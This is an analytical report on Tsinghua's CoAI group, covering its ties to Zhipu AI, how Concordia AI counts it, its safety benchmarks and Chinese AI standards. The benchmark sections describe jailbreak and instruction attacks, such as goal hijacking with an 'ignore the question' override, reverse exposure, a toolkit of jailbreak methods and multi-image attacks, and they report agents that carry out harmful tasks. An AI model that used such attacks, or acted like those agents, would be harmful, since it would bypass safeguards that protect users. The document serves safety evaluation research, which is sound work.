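# Tsinghua University's CoAI group in China's AI safety research and policy discussion

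## Huang Minlie's group and its ties to Zhipu AI and other Tsinghua laboratories

Huang Minlie (黄民烈) leads the Conversational AI (CoAI) group in the computer science department of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The group began with work on chatbots and now also publishes tests, tools and studies on the safety of large language models.

The same department houses the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), the laboratory of the computer scientist Tang Jie. Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai, grew out of KEG and develops the GLM family of language models. CoAI has written papers with Zhipu's staff, some CoAI students have interned there, and Zhipu reportedly bought a start-up that Huang founded. These ties give CoAI a better chance than most safety groups of getting its methods into a developer's products, but they also give it reasons to judge those products leniently.

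*Alignment* means making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend or value. Researchers use the word both for getting a model to do what the user asked and for getting it to avoid doing harm, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models.

The Chinese term 人工智能安全 is harder to translate because 安全 means both safety and security. The term covers preventing AI systems from causing harm (such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm) and protecting those systems from attack (such as someone copying a model or tricking it into dropping its rules). The translation newsletter ChinAI uses "safety/security" in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A Chinese institution that works on 人工智能安全 may do either or both, so an English reader who sees only "AI safety" can easily mistake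 one for the other.

### From emotional chatbots to alignment

Huang received his doctorate from Tsinghua in 2006 and worked on dialogue systems, reading comprehension and sentiment analysis, according to Coursalytics' *Minlie Huang*. The Guardian and MIT Technology Review covered his "emotional chatting machines", programs meant to reply with fitting emotion.

By 2024 Huang was lecturing on how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The abstract of his talk, on the Knowledge-NLP workshop's page *Prof. Minlie Huang*, includes the line "the more intelligent AI is, the more dangerous it is". His topics included scalable oversight (helping people supervise work they can't check unaided), weak-to-strong generalisation (training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one) and automatic red-teaming (using software to attack a model and find its failures). In *Model Extrapolation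 Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that alignment training changes a model's parameters only slightly, and look for ways to make that training cheaper.

Work on companion chatbots is closely related to safety, because a program that comforts lonely people must not say cruel or dangerous things to them. CoAI included safety among the criteria when it evaluated its own role-playing model in 2023. SafetyBench, the group's multiple-choice safety test, dates from the same year. The group continued its chatbot work alongside its safety research.

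Huang's biographies differ on his rank. The workshop page lists him as a full professor, deputy director of the Intelligent Technology and Systems Laboratory and deputy director of Tsinghua's Foundation Model Center. SCAI's *Minlie Huang* (2025), a contributor page for a Singapore AI conference, lists him as an associate professor. The Singapore page is probably an old biography under a new date, since it credits him with over 50 papers and the workshop page with more than 150. It also lists companies other than Zhipu that he has worked with: Microsoft, Google, ExxonMobil, Tencent, Sogou, Baidu and Samsung.

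### Shared people: KEG, Zhipu and the Foundation Model Research Center

Zhipu's origin is not in dispute. The company rests on research from KEG, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, dates its founding by Tsinghua researchers to 2019 and the first GLM release to March 2021. Tsinghua's present stake is less clear. The university "backed" Zhipu, according to TechNode's *Zhipu secures $1.4 billion strategic investment from Shanghai state funds* (2025), but the article does not explain what the backing consists of. (The headline is also out by a factor of ten. The investment was RMB 1 billion, about $140 million.)

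*CharacterGLM* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists Tang Jie and his colleague Yuxiao Dong under both Zhipu AI and KEG, and Huang under both CoAI and a company called Lingxin AI. *AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023), which first appeared in the same month, lists Tang and Dong only under KEG and Huang only under CoAI. Affiliation lines are the easiest evidence of such ties to collect, but those in *AlignBench* leave out the company ties of all three researchers.

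Huang has a different kind of tie within the university through his post at the Foundation Model Center (usually called the Foundation Model Research Center in English), a Tsinghua body for building and studying large models that he helps run. His biography does not connect the post with Zhipu. The centre matters more for how safety research is counted, because Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that surveys Chinese safety research, treats it and CoAI as one group.

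### Ownership: Lingxin AI

The group's strongest tie to Zhipu is through Lingxin AI (聆心智能), a start-up Huang founded in late 2021. Zhipu invested in its first funding round that year and again in 2023, then bought the whole company, according to TechNode's *Chinese tech firm Zhipu AI reportedly acquires AI startup Ling Xin Intelligence* (2023), which cites a 22 September report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr. An industry insider valued Lingxin at hundreds of millions of yuan (100 million yuan is about $14 million). A month before the report, Lingxin had begun invitation-only testing of Echo, a model for "empathy and companionship" that it developed with CoAI.

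Huang does not seem to have run the firm day to day. In *聆心智能发布超拟人大模型,使AI兼具“智商”与“情商”*, a Huanqiu article on Lingxin's launch of a "super-humanlike" model, Zheng (2023) quotes Zhang Yijia as chief executive and describes the company as a product of Tsinghua's computer science department.

TechNode did not report what Huang received for his company. If he took Zhipu shares and still holds them, he has a direct financial interest in how GLM models fare. That interest would have become more valuable on 8 January 2026, when Zhipu listed in Hong Kong at a market value that CAISI puts at $7 billion. If he took cash, only an old business relationship remains, which warrants much less suspicion. Zhipu's listing prospectus is the natural place to check which he received.

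### AlignBench

AlignBench is a Chinese-language test of how well a model serves its users. It has 683 questions in eight categories, including mathematics, logical reasoning, role play and professional knowledge. Of the 18 authors, 11 list Zhipu as an affiliation, six list KEG (Xiao Liu, Xuanyu Lei, Shengyuan Wang, Yifan Xu, Dong and Tang) and six list CoAI; several list more than one. Three of the six from CoAI (Zhuoer Feng, Bosi Wen and Jiale Cheng) were interns at Zhipu when they did the work. The corresponding authors are Tang and Dong, so KEG led and CoAI contributed. In the acknowledgements, Liu and colleagues thank the science ministry, the national natural science foundation and the New Cornerstone Science Foundation, but no company.

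They took some questions from an online chat service they don't name and had researchers write harder ones. GPT-4 drafted a reference answer to each question, and human annotators corrected it. About two thirds of the questions depend on facts, and for these the annotators also searched the web for evidence. Three models (GPT-3.5, Zhipu's ChatGLM and iFlytek's Sparkdesk) then answered the questions, and the team discarded the half that the models answered best.

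AlignBench uses GPT-4 to score a model's answers. GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer, which counts as an 8, then writes an explanation and gives a score from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues checked these scores against human ratings of 3,200 answers from eight models. The correlation was moderate for single answers, at 0.64, and 0.998 for each model's average score, though the eight models differed so much in strength that they were easy to rank. AlignBench is therefore reasonably good for ranking models but unreliable for grading a single answer.

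AlignBench uses "alignment" to mean helpfulness in Chinese, and it does not test safety. Its questions had to be "safe and insensitive", so a model that would explain how to make a bomb loses no points for that willingness. The paper's inclusion in a list of Chinese alignment research is therefore not evidence of work on preventing harm.

The benchmark could show Zhipu's engineers where their model needed improvement. Zhipu's chatglm-turbo averaged 7.49 on language tasks and 5.00 on reasoning, while the best GPT-4 version scored 8.29 and 7.73. Liu and colleagues report that Zhipu's competitors, the developers of Qwen, DeepSeek, Yi and Baichuan, also adopted the benchmark. *COIG-P* (2025), a project on Chinese training data, used it as its main test with a newer judge model.

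Zhipu's chatglm-turbo finished first among the Chinese models with 6.24, a tenth of a point ahead of Baidu's Ernie Bot. The benchmark's design mostly worked against Zhipu's model, despite the group's ties to the company. The filter removed questions that ChatGLM, among other models, answered easily. Mathematics and logic, where Zhipu is weak, make up only 30% of the questions but count for half of the overall mark. If the team had weighted every question equally, the lead over Ernie Bot would have been about 0.23 instead of 0.10. The judge was an OpenAI model. The questions themselves could still have given Zhipu an advantage, because if the unnamed chat service was Zhipu's own, its model may have had more practice with that sort of request.

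### CharacterGLM

The roles were reversed in CharacterGLM, which has Huang as its corresponding author. Six of its 17 authors belong to CoAI, seven to Lingxin and three to Zhipu, with Huang counted in both CoAI and Lingxin.

CharacterGLM plays characters such as a historical figure, a classmate, a hero from a novel or a "virtual love" interest. Zhou and colleagues collected dialogues by paying pairs of people to act out a character and a conversation partner, having GPT-4 invent more conversations, and taking others by hand from novels and scripts. They used these dialogues to train versions of Zhipu's ChatGLM with 6 billion to 66 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Early users then talked to a prototype and corrected replies they disliked, and the team trained on those corrections too. In one comparison, ten annotators each created four characters and talked to CharacterGLM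 and GPT-3.5 side by side for at least 20 turns, picking the better reply each time. Zhou and colleagues report that their model beat most of the leading closed models on consistency, human-likeness and engagement. They released the smallest model and 1,034 of the dialogues, and offered access to the larger models through a programming interface.

The purpose was clearly commercial from the start. Zhipu supplied the base model, CoAI contributed its years of work on empathetic dialogue, and Lingxin provided the product. Zheng describes a question-and-answer service for children made with the company Hongen, a deal to give digital humans more emotional range, and a group chat with six characters from a television drama. If 36Kr's report is right, Zhipu owned all of this within weeks.

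Zhou and colleagues included safety among their criteria when they built the model. But they also trained it to be engaging, which they value because it encourages a "long-term connection" between user and character. A companion that people find hard to leave may itself be a hazard, and in this case the safety researchers were also working to make the model engaging.

### Do the ties make Zhipu's models safer?

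Zhipu and its Tsinghua partners used CoAI's safety work in at least one GLM document, their 2024 technical report on GLM-4, which lists Huang as an author. They reported the model's results on CoAI's SafetyBench, where it scored slightly below OpenAI's GPT-4 models.

Neither the SafetyBench score nor the two joint papers shows that CoAI's work made Zhipu's products safer. A multiple-choice test measures whether a model can pick out the safe answer, but a model that can do so may still give a dangerous one when a user pushes it. A published score also doesn't mean that anyone changed the model because of it. Better evidence would be a GLM release that Zhipu trained on CoAI's safety data, or one that it held back or fixed after a poor result on a CoAI test.

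Chinese AI developers rarely publish safety results for their models. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including Zhipu, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it could match a published safety result to 31 of them, and only nine had such a result at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813. These totals cover all nine companies, so Zhipu may be better or worse than the rest, and any of them may have run tests without publishing the results. If having a safety group nearby led Zhipu to publish routinely, it would be a marked exception among these developers.

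Outside graders put Zhipu somewhere in the middle. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a graded comparison of AI companies, reported that Zhipu disclosed more about its risk assessments than before but remained outside the top group. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), DeepSeek was the only Chinese company with a failing grade. Neither edition establishes what caused these results. Chinese regulation already requires content labels and incident reports, and the institute's reviewers credited Chinese firms for such practices.

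The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has also evaluated GLM models. In July 2025 it rated the risk of 15 models, four of them GLM. According to ChinAI, it rated one model's risk "controllable", three low, nine medium and two high, but most results were anonymous. The GLM models could therefore be the four safest, or could include the two rated high risk.

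The risks now go beyond rude or reckless chat. In a test of software exploitation that Willison (2026) quotes, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials. A questionnaire about ethics and mental health does not measure that ability, and we can learn little about it from whatever CoAI contributed to GLM-4 in 2024.

The conflict of interest is real, but its size is unknown. Huang sold a company to Zhipu, according to 36Kr. He is also credited on Zhipu's model report, and his students have worked in its offices. CoAI is therefore not an outside examiner when it tests Zhipu's GLM models. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers made a similar complaint about the whole industry, saying that the external reviewers companies rely on are not truly independent. AlignBench offers some reassurance because its scoring did not favour Zhipu. Liu and colleagues also published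 the questions and code, so a rival who doubts a ranking can rerun it. Rivals cannot check private tests or the choice of what to test in this way, so it matters there whether Huang still owns a stake in the company.

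## How Concordia AI's reports count the group

Concordia AI (安远AI), a Beijing social enterprise, has been counting Chinese AI safety research since October 2023. It listed CoAI among notable research groups in both 2023 and 2024. The 2024 listing is good evidence that Huang's group was publishing steadily on the safety of large models, but much weaker evidence about the quality of those papers and almost none about whether anyone used them.

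### Concordia AI and its reports

Concordia AI works on AI safety and governance. Brian Tse founded and runs it, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025). Concordia AI's main reference work is the report "State of AI Safety in China", with editions in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. The reports cover technical research, regulation, diplomacy and company practice.

Concordia AI's reports have readers abroad. Tse shared the first edition with other guests at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Concordia AI then briefed over a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution, according to the second edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that a Concordia AI delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026. Being listed in the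 reports can therefore introduce a Chinese laboratory to people who would not otherwise come across it.

Concordia AI also works with one of the institutions it counts, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the two partnered in 2025 on a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. A fixed counting rule leaves Concordia AI little room to favour a partner, but it has more when choosing which papers to feature.

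### How a group got on the 2024 list

For the 2024 edition, Concordia AI first collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. It kept only those about "frontier" AI, which it defined as general-purpose models at least as capable as GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, and specialised models with dangerous capabilities, such as some used in bioengineering. This definition excluded GPT-3, which was not capable enough, and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which is narrow and carries little risk.

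The papers also had to be about safety rather than security, so Concordia AI left out work on protecting model weights from theft, on data security and on the physical protection of AI facilities. It still counted work on two topics that belong to both fields: the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, and the resistance of models to adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model misbehave). The second topic includes jailbreaking, or tricking a chatbot into dropping its rules. Excluding security therefore lowers the count less for a group that studies chatbots, like CoAI, than for one that studies how to protect servers.

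Concordia AI then labelled the last two or three people listed on each paper "anchor" authors. It assumed they probably guided the research, since senior researchers in computer science are usually listed last. It counted a laboratory as a "key" research group if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on at least three papers in the dataset.

One person has to reach the threshold alone. A laboratory where four professors each guided two safety papers would miss the list despite having eight in total, while a laboratory where a single professor guided three would make it. The list is also unranked, so a laboratory with three papers gets the same entry as one with thirty.

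### From 13 groups to 11

Concordia AI's list had 13 groups in October 2023 and 11 in May 2024. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI removed five groups that had published too little relevant work since 2023. It added four: ByteDance's Responsible AI team, a computer vision laboratory at Peking University, the AI Security Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua's Natural Language Processing Lab. It also merged CoAI and the Foundation Model Research Center into one entry.

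The sum works only if CoAI and the centre had separate entries in 2023, so Huang's work took up two of the original 13 places. Concordia AI merged them because he had led all the relevant work at both. This was a sensible correction, since the same three papers with Huang as last author could otherwise have qualified both bodies.

CoAI's continued inclusion is more significant than its first appearance on the list. Concordia AI attributes the shorter list to "a much higher bar for inclusion", which more than a third of the old entries did not meet. Huang led all the relevant work, so he was presumably the anchor author of at least three qualifying papers in a little over a year.

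The joint entry lists the centre beside CoAI, so a reader might mistake the whole centre for a safety laboratory. "Tsinghua" in Concordia AI's reports also does not necessarily refer to Huang's group, since the Natural Language Processing Lab has its own entry.

### Honours and featured papers

Concordia AI used two kinds of honour as a rough guide to quality. One was a self-reported best-paper award or nomination at any of nine leading machine learning conferences. The other was a place on Stanford researchers' list of the top 2% of scientists in each field by citations. Eight of the 11 groups, including the joint CoAI entry, had an anchor author with at least one of these honours. Six groups had the conference honour and seven had a highly cited researcher, so five must have had both.

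For CoAI, these measures are better evidence of a strong research career than of strong safety research. The citation data stop at the end of 2022, before SafetyBench existed, and a conference award could be for work from any point in a career, including Huang's earlier years working on chatbots. Concordia AI concedes that the measures are "incomplete and lagging", but infers that the groups' future safety work will probably be high quality. That inference is reasonable given the researchers' ability, but it is little evidence of the quality of the papers they have already written.

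The same edition has 15 pages on notable technical papers but credits none of the papers to CoAI. It does include two other Tsinghua groups, the Statistical AI and Learning Group and the Institute for AI Industry Research. The first appears twice, once for attacking the chatbots Bard and GPT-4V with doctored images and once for attacking systems made of several cooperating AI agents. Shanghai AI Lab has three papers in these pages.

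Timing is probably part of the explanation. Nearly all the featured papers came from the six months before May 2024, and CoAI had released SafetyBench in September 2023. Concordia AI was also looking for tests of newer dangers. It highlighted Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench, which has more than 200 questions on matters such as chemical harm and malware, and a Tianjin University benchmark that tests for "power-seeking". It welcomed such work as a step beyond testing for toxicity, bias and forbidden content. SafetyBench, which has questions on ethics and mental health, was closer to that earlier testing.

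The omission does not imply a judgment of CoAI, because Concordia AI chose the featured papers separately from the key groups. Several of the featured teams are not on the list of 11.

### CoAI's place in a much larger field

The number of key groups in Chinese AI safety research rose from 11 when Concordia AI first listed CoAI to 24 by December 2024, on the same three-paper threshold, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year. Most of the new groups were at universities, but the number of company laboratories also rose, from two to five. Monthly output had held steady during 2024, so Concordia AI suggested that interest might have levelled off.

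EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives figures from the July 2026 edition of Concordia AI's report that show China's AI safety output roughly tripling from its 2024 average.

| Period | Frontier safety papers a month | Key groups |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | about 6 | 13, under a looser rule |
| Six months to spring 2024 | nearly 15 | 11 |
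| 2024 as a whole | about 18 | 24 in December |
| June 2025 | around 36 | |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

The growth rate is uncertain because the last two rows are single months and the others are averages, but the direction is clear. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China*, recorded after a visit in July 2026, also gives a figure of 50 to 60 papers a month, from Concordia AI's database.

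The rise from 11 groups to 24 may partly reflect a longer counting period. The May 2024 count covered about 13 months of papers, while the database behind the December count covered about 20, from April 2023 to mid-December 2024. If three papers anywhere in the longer period were enough, some groups qualified only because they had more time to publish. CoAI had already qualified in May, so it could not have dropped off under that rule.

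As the field grows, three papers also become a smaller share of its output. The monthly averages imply that the 2024 dataset held about 130 papers, so three were more than 2% of the total. At the pace of April 2026, Chinese researchers would produce nearly 700 papers a year, and three would be less than 0.5%. Yet the number of key groups rose only from 24 to 28 while monthly output tripled. Either Concordia AI has tightened its rule again, or established groups are writing most of the additional papers.

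Shanghai AI Lab co-authored roughly one paper in ten, according to EconoTimes. At April's pace, that is nearly six papers a month, about twice the 2024 threshold for a researcher's output in a full year. The lab may not have led all of that work, since a co-author's contribution can be small. Still, a list that gives Shanghai AI Lab and CoAI one entry each doesn't show what may be a large difference in output.

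CoAI's last confirmed listing is from May 2024, and it is unconfirmed whether the group appears in the 2025 or 2026 edition. Of the 28 groups in the 2026 edition, 20 are at universities, but EconoTimes does not name them. The 2026 report and a companion website came out on 14 July, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Visitors to the website can browse the database by paper and by research group. CoAI could be listed there under the Foundation Model Research Center, so a search for "CoAI" alone might miss it.

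### What the count can and cannot measure

Concordia AI counts each paper equally, however widely it is read or used, so Zhipu's use of SafetyBench and its competitors' use of AlignBench add nothing to CoAI's total. The count would also miss any advice that Huang gave to a regulator or a company. EconoTimes points out that the figures measure published research, not funding or jobs. The host of The Cognitive Revolution also thinks that counting papers is not a great measure, though he uses the numbers to show how quickly the field has grown.

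Still, the measure suits China better than it would the United States. Many American safety researchers work at non-profit organisations, while in China, according to The Cognitive Revolution, universities do the equivalent work. University researchers are under pressure to publish, so a count of papers probably captures a good share of their work, though it captures less of what happens inside companies.

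The anchor-author rule favours professors with many students. A professor who supervises twenty can reach three safety papers while giving each one little attention. A young researcher who designs and runs a study but is listed as first author adds nothing to the group's count unless a colleague near the end of the author list gets the credit. A paper whose last three authors come from three laboratories can also count in full for each laboratory.

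These distortions matter less for CoAI's place on the list than for what we infer from it. Concordia AI looked at the work and concluded that Huang had led it, which is better than relying on the order of names. But the entry measures one professor's output and doesn't show whether anyone else at CoAI could lead a safety project if Huang moved on to something else.

Concordia AI acknowledges in *The State of AI Safety in China* that leaving out smaller models excludes many safety-relevant papers. It says this is one reason why research on the inner workings of models looks scarce, since much of that research uses small ones. It argues that a narrow rule produces a clearly defined dataset in which it can have high confidence. This is a good argument for using the dataset to compare one year with the next. It is less convincing for assessing a particular group, because the dataset excludes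 CoAI's work on chatbots before April 2023, whatever its bearing on safety. Concordia AI tells readers to look at the papers and judge their quality for themselves.

In these counts, "frontier" describes the model that a paper studies, and the danger it addresses may be quite ordinary. The featured work in 2024 includes watermarks for AI-written text, deepfake detection and a test of whether chatbots respect Chinese values such as harmony. CoAI's entry is therefore not evidence that the group was working on catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of an AI system.

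## The group's part in Chinese evaluations, standards and policy discussion

CoAI's main contribution to Chinese AI safety is a series of free public tests and tools, which other researchers were still using and criticising in 2026. Other institutions handle government-backed testing and standard-setting, and the leaders and partners they have publicly named do not include Huang or his group.

### The 2023 safety assessment

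In April 2023 the group published *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a safety test for Chinese-language chatbots. The test covers eight ordinary kinds of harm: insults, discrimination, crime, sensitive (especially political) topics, physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, and ethics. It also includes six "instruction attacks", in which the wording of a request leads the model to give an unsafe response. In goal hijacking, for instance, the user asks a question and then tells the model to ignore it and repeat a harmful sentence. In reverse exposure, the user asks for a list of gambling sites, supposedly to block them.

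Crowd workers wrote nearly 8,900 prompts and earned double pay for those that produced an unsafe answer. The group published about a quarter of the prompts and kept the rest private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, judged each answer safe or unsafe. A model's score in each of the 14 scenarios is its share of safe answers, and its total score is the unweighted average of the 14.

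ChatGPT came first among the 15 models, scoring 98.4 on the public prompts, ahead of two versions of Zhipu's ChatGLM at 96.9 and 96.8. MiniChat, a model from CoAI and Lingxin, came fourth with 92.2. The group was therefore grading its own model and two from an investor in Huang's company.

Sun and colleagues report that every model did worse under instruction attacks than in the ordinary scenarios, but six of the 12 models on their leaderboard for the public prompts did better under attack. All six were weak models, which may have been too poor at following instructions to follow the malicious ones.

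### SafetyBench

In September 2023, the group released *SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023), a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. The multiple-choice format avoids the expense of having people mark free-form answers and the errors models make when marking them. The group kept seven of the earlier categories and dropped sensitive topics, because the accepted answer to a political question may differ between the two languages. About 2,000 questions came from exams, many of them for middle schools, and ChatGPT drafted about 3,500. The rest came from existing datasets.

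Here is an invented question of the same type, for the physical health category:

> Oil in a frying pan catches fire. What should you do first? (A) Pour water on it. (B) Turn off the heat and cover the pan with a lid. (C) Carry the pan outside. (D) Blow on the flames.

The correct answer is B. If the model replies "B", a program extracts the letter, checks it against the answer key and records one mark. Any other letter earns nothing. If the program can't find a single clear answer, it picks an option at random, which gives the model a one-in-four chance of getting this question right. The final score is the percentage of all questions answered correctly, so this mark is worth about 0.009 percentage points. Random guessing on every question would score 36.7%.

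The mark shows that the model can recognise the safe action, but it doesn't show whether the model would have suggested the lid unprompted. SafetyBench also contains no adversarial prompts.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether SafetyBench scores relate to what models write. They took 70 difficult Chinese questions, rewrote each as two ordinary requests, one that still listed the options and one that was open-ended, and judged the answers of six models by hand. The share of safe answers had a correlation with the test score of 0.99 when the options were listed and 0.91 when the request was open-ended, but every model looked much safer on the open-ended requests. Baichuan-chat-13B, for example, chose the right option only 22.9% of the time, yet 75.7% of its open-ended answers were safe. Six models is a small sample, but the result supports using SafetyBench to rank models, though not to estimate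 how often a model gives safe advice.

GPT-4 led the 25 models with about 89% in both languages, nearly ten points ahead of GPT-3.5. On a filtered set of 2,100 Chinese questions, GPT-4 scored 89.7% and Zhipu's ChatGLM2 came second with 86.8%. Tang Jie co-wrote the paper. These scores are now out of date. Some of GPT-4's mistakes came from not knowing a term such as "sugar mama", so the test partly measures general knowledge, and a newer model could score higher simply because it knows more.

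### Agents, attacks and images

An agent, a model that uses tools such as email or a database, can take dangerous actions as well as produce dangerous text. *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,000 test cases in 349 simulated environments. In one case, a user asks for the current infection rate. One tool returns an incorrect figure of 50%, and the agent could discover the error by using a second tool. The agent fails the test if it reports the figure without checking it.

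The group labelled 4,000 records of such interactions by hand and used them to train a small model as the scorer. On 200 further records, it was right 91.5% of the time, against 75.5% for GPT-4o. The paper's headline result was that none of the 16 agents reached a safety score of 60%. The best, Claude 3 Opus, scored 59.8%, but the scorer errs on about one record in twelve, so the true score could be above or below 60%. There is much stronger evidence that the agents were less safe when acting than when only talking. On average, they behaved safely in 68% of cases without tools but only 30% of cases with them.

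Describing ten common failures in the prompt, with examples, didn't close that gap, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored below 70%. All the agents in the study ran on models from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how agents in use now would perform.

*AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, February 2025) presents a toolkit for experiments on chatbots. It puts 13 jailbreak methods, 16 defences and seven ways of scoring answers behind one interface, so that researchers can try each attack against each defence without rebuilding them. Zhang, Lei and colleagues tried it with 50 harmful requests on Vicuna, an older model with weak safety training, and found that the scoring sometimes made the comparisons inconsistent or unfair.

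*The Side Effects of Being Smart* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) introduced MIR-SafetyBench, the group's more recent test for models that read images. Each of its 2,676 items contains two to four images, and the harmful meaning emerges only when the model connects the images with the text. One type of item combines a picture of a secure site, a photograph taken there secretly, and a question about what happened in between.

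Attacks succeeded against all 19 models, at rates from 15% for GPT-5.1 to 88% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. The latter is made by Zhipu, the group's closest commercial partner. This last-place result in a CoAI paper is better evidence of the group's independence than any of the 2023 rankings, though the model is small.

Chen and colleagues argue that better reasoning can make a model more vulnerable, because a weak model may fail to understand the harmful request. Nearly half of the safe answers from one older model, LLaVA-1.5, were such misunderstandings. But GPT-5.1 reasons well and was also the safest, so they limit the claim to models working near the limit of their abilities. The success rates are also higher than they would be for a random set of such puzzles, because Chen and colleagues selected for items that drew a harmful answer from a small Qwen model. This may have made the test particularly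 hard for related models.

### Who uses the tests, and who objects to them

Researchers have used the group's data for training as well as testing. *A Method for Enhancing the Safety of Large Model Generation* (2025) took most of its safety training data from Safety-Prompts, a library of 100,000 prompts and model answers that CoAI released with the 2023 assessment. *FormalJudge* (2026) used Agent-SafetyBench to test a method for overseeing agents. As of August 2026, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) still listed Agent-SafetyBench as having the most test cases of any safety benchmark in its survey. It cited the 60% result as a reason to develop formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system obeys given rules.

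The main objection to Agent-SafetyBench is that its test environments are artificial. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) criticises it for relying on tool results that a language model generates or the designers fix in advance. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) contrasts Agent-SafetyBench's simulated Python environments with the commercial-grade platforms used in its own 580 scenarios. Both papers promote rival benchmarks, but the criticism is fair and applies to most of the field. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 34 of 40 agent benchmarks used sandboxes and that nobody had validated the results against real incidents.

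Complaints about the chatbot tests began almost immediately. In October 2023, *SC-Safety* (2023) objected that existing Chinese tests were too easy, with most models scoring above 95%, and that they used only single prompts or multiple-choice questions. The first complaint fits the top scores on the April 2023 leaderboard but not SafetyBench, where 22 of the 25 models scored below 80%. Later papers raise the second complaint too. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), which lists SafetyBench among the multiple-choice tests, cites evidence that the order and labelling of the options can change a model's answers. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which cites both SafetyBench and Agent-SafetyBench, describes earlier work as providing limited evidence about how risks unfold over many turns.

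CoAI's tests also count every failure equally, so an insult lowers a model's score as much as instructions for a serious crime. This is typical of safety benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79% of 210 benchmarks score safety only as pass or fail.

### CAICT's tests and the industry ministry's benchmark

Other researchers' use of the CoAI group's work does not imply that the state uses it. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has run its own AI safety benchmark since April 2024. Companies register their models, and CAICT tests them and issues certificates. According to ChinAI, CAICT works with the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body, to recruit companies.

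In February 2026 CAICT expanded the benchmark to cover deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse and agents. In its first results of the year, agents that run on users' own devices rarely produced harmful text, but many failed to refuse harmful tasks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. CoAI had found much the same contrast in 2024. This agreement makes the findings more credible but doesn't suggest that CAICT borrowed from CoAI.

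CoAI's work is more likely to have reached CAICT through Zhipu. In December 2024 Zhipu and 16 other companies signed the alliance's safety commitments, and CAICT asked them to report on their safety teams and evaluation datasets, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Zhipu had already used SafetyBench on GLM-4 and could have listed it, but there is no confirmation that it did. Even if it did, that would not mean CoAI had a role in designing CAICT's tests.

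The industry ministry's second project is a benchmark for generative AI. On 13 July 2026 its National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre invited companies and experts to help build it. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The article names no participants because the centre was still recruiting. CoAI would be an obvious candidate because it has built tests for several of these dimensions.

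The ministry's benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories. Its categories overlap with CoAI's own, but they more likely come from China's standards for generative AI than from the group's work.

### TC260's standards and working group

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published a technical document on generative AI in 2024. It names more than 30 risks, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated it. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), another Chinese safety test, openly takes its categories from this document. It has five categories and 31 types of risk, according to *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The ministry's numbers are the same, so it probably started from TC260's list too.

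TC260 could have taken its list from CoAI, but the similarities between them are weak evidence that it did. The group published its categories in April 2023, six months before TC260's first draft. Both cover discrimination and privacy, but researchers everywhere recognise those two risks. The more distinctive part of the TC260 document is its guidance on questions about China's political system and history. CoAI included sensitive topics in its first assessment but left them out of SafetyBench.

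The requirements became a national standard on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), from China's market regulator, SAMR, covers training data, models and protective measures, with an appendix on evaluation methods. In the introduction to its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are. Chinese national standards name their drafters in the foreword, so an entry there for Huang or CoAI would be proper evidence of participation, but it is unconfirmed whether there is one.

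In March 2026 TC260 set up WG9, a working group for AI safety. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs it, and its four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police ministry research institute and the state's information security evaluation centre. None represents Tsinghua. But two of TC260's priorities for 2026 suit CoAI well: agents, and services that imitate human companionship and conversation. A professor could contribute as an ordinary member or by drafting a single standard without appearing in a list of leaders.

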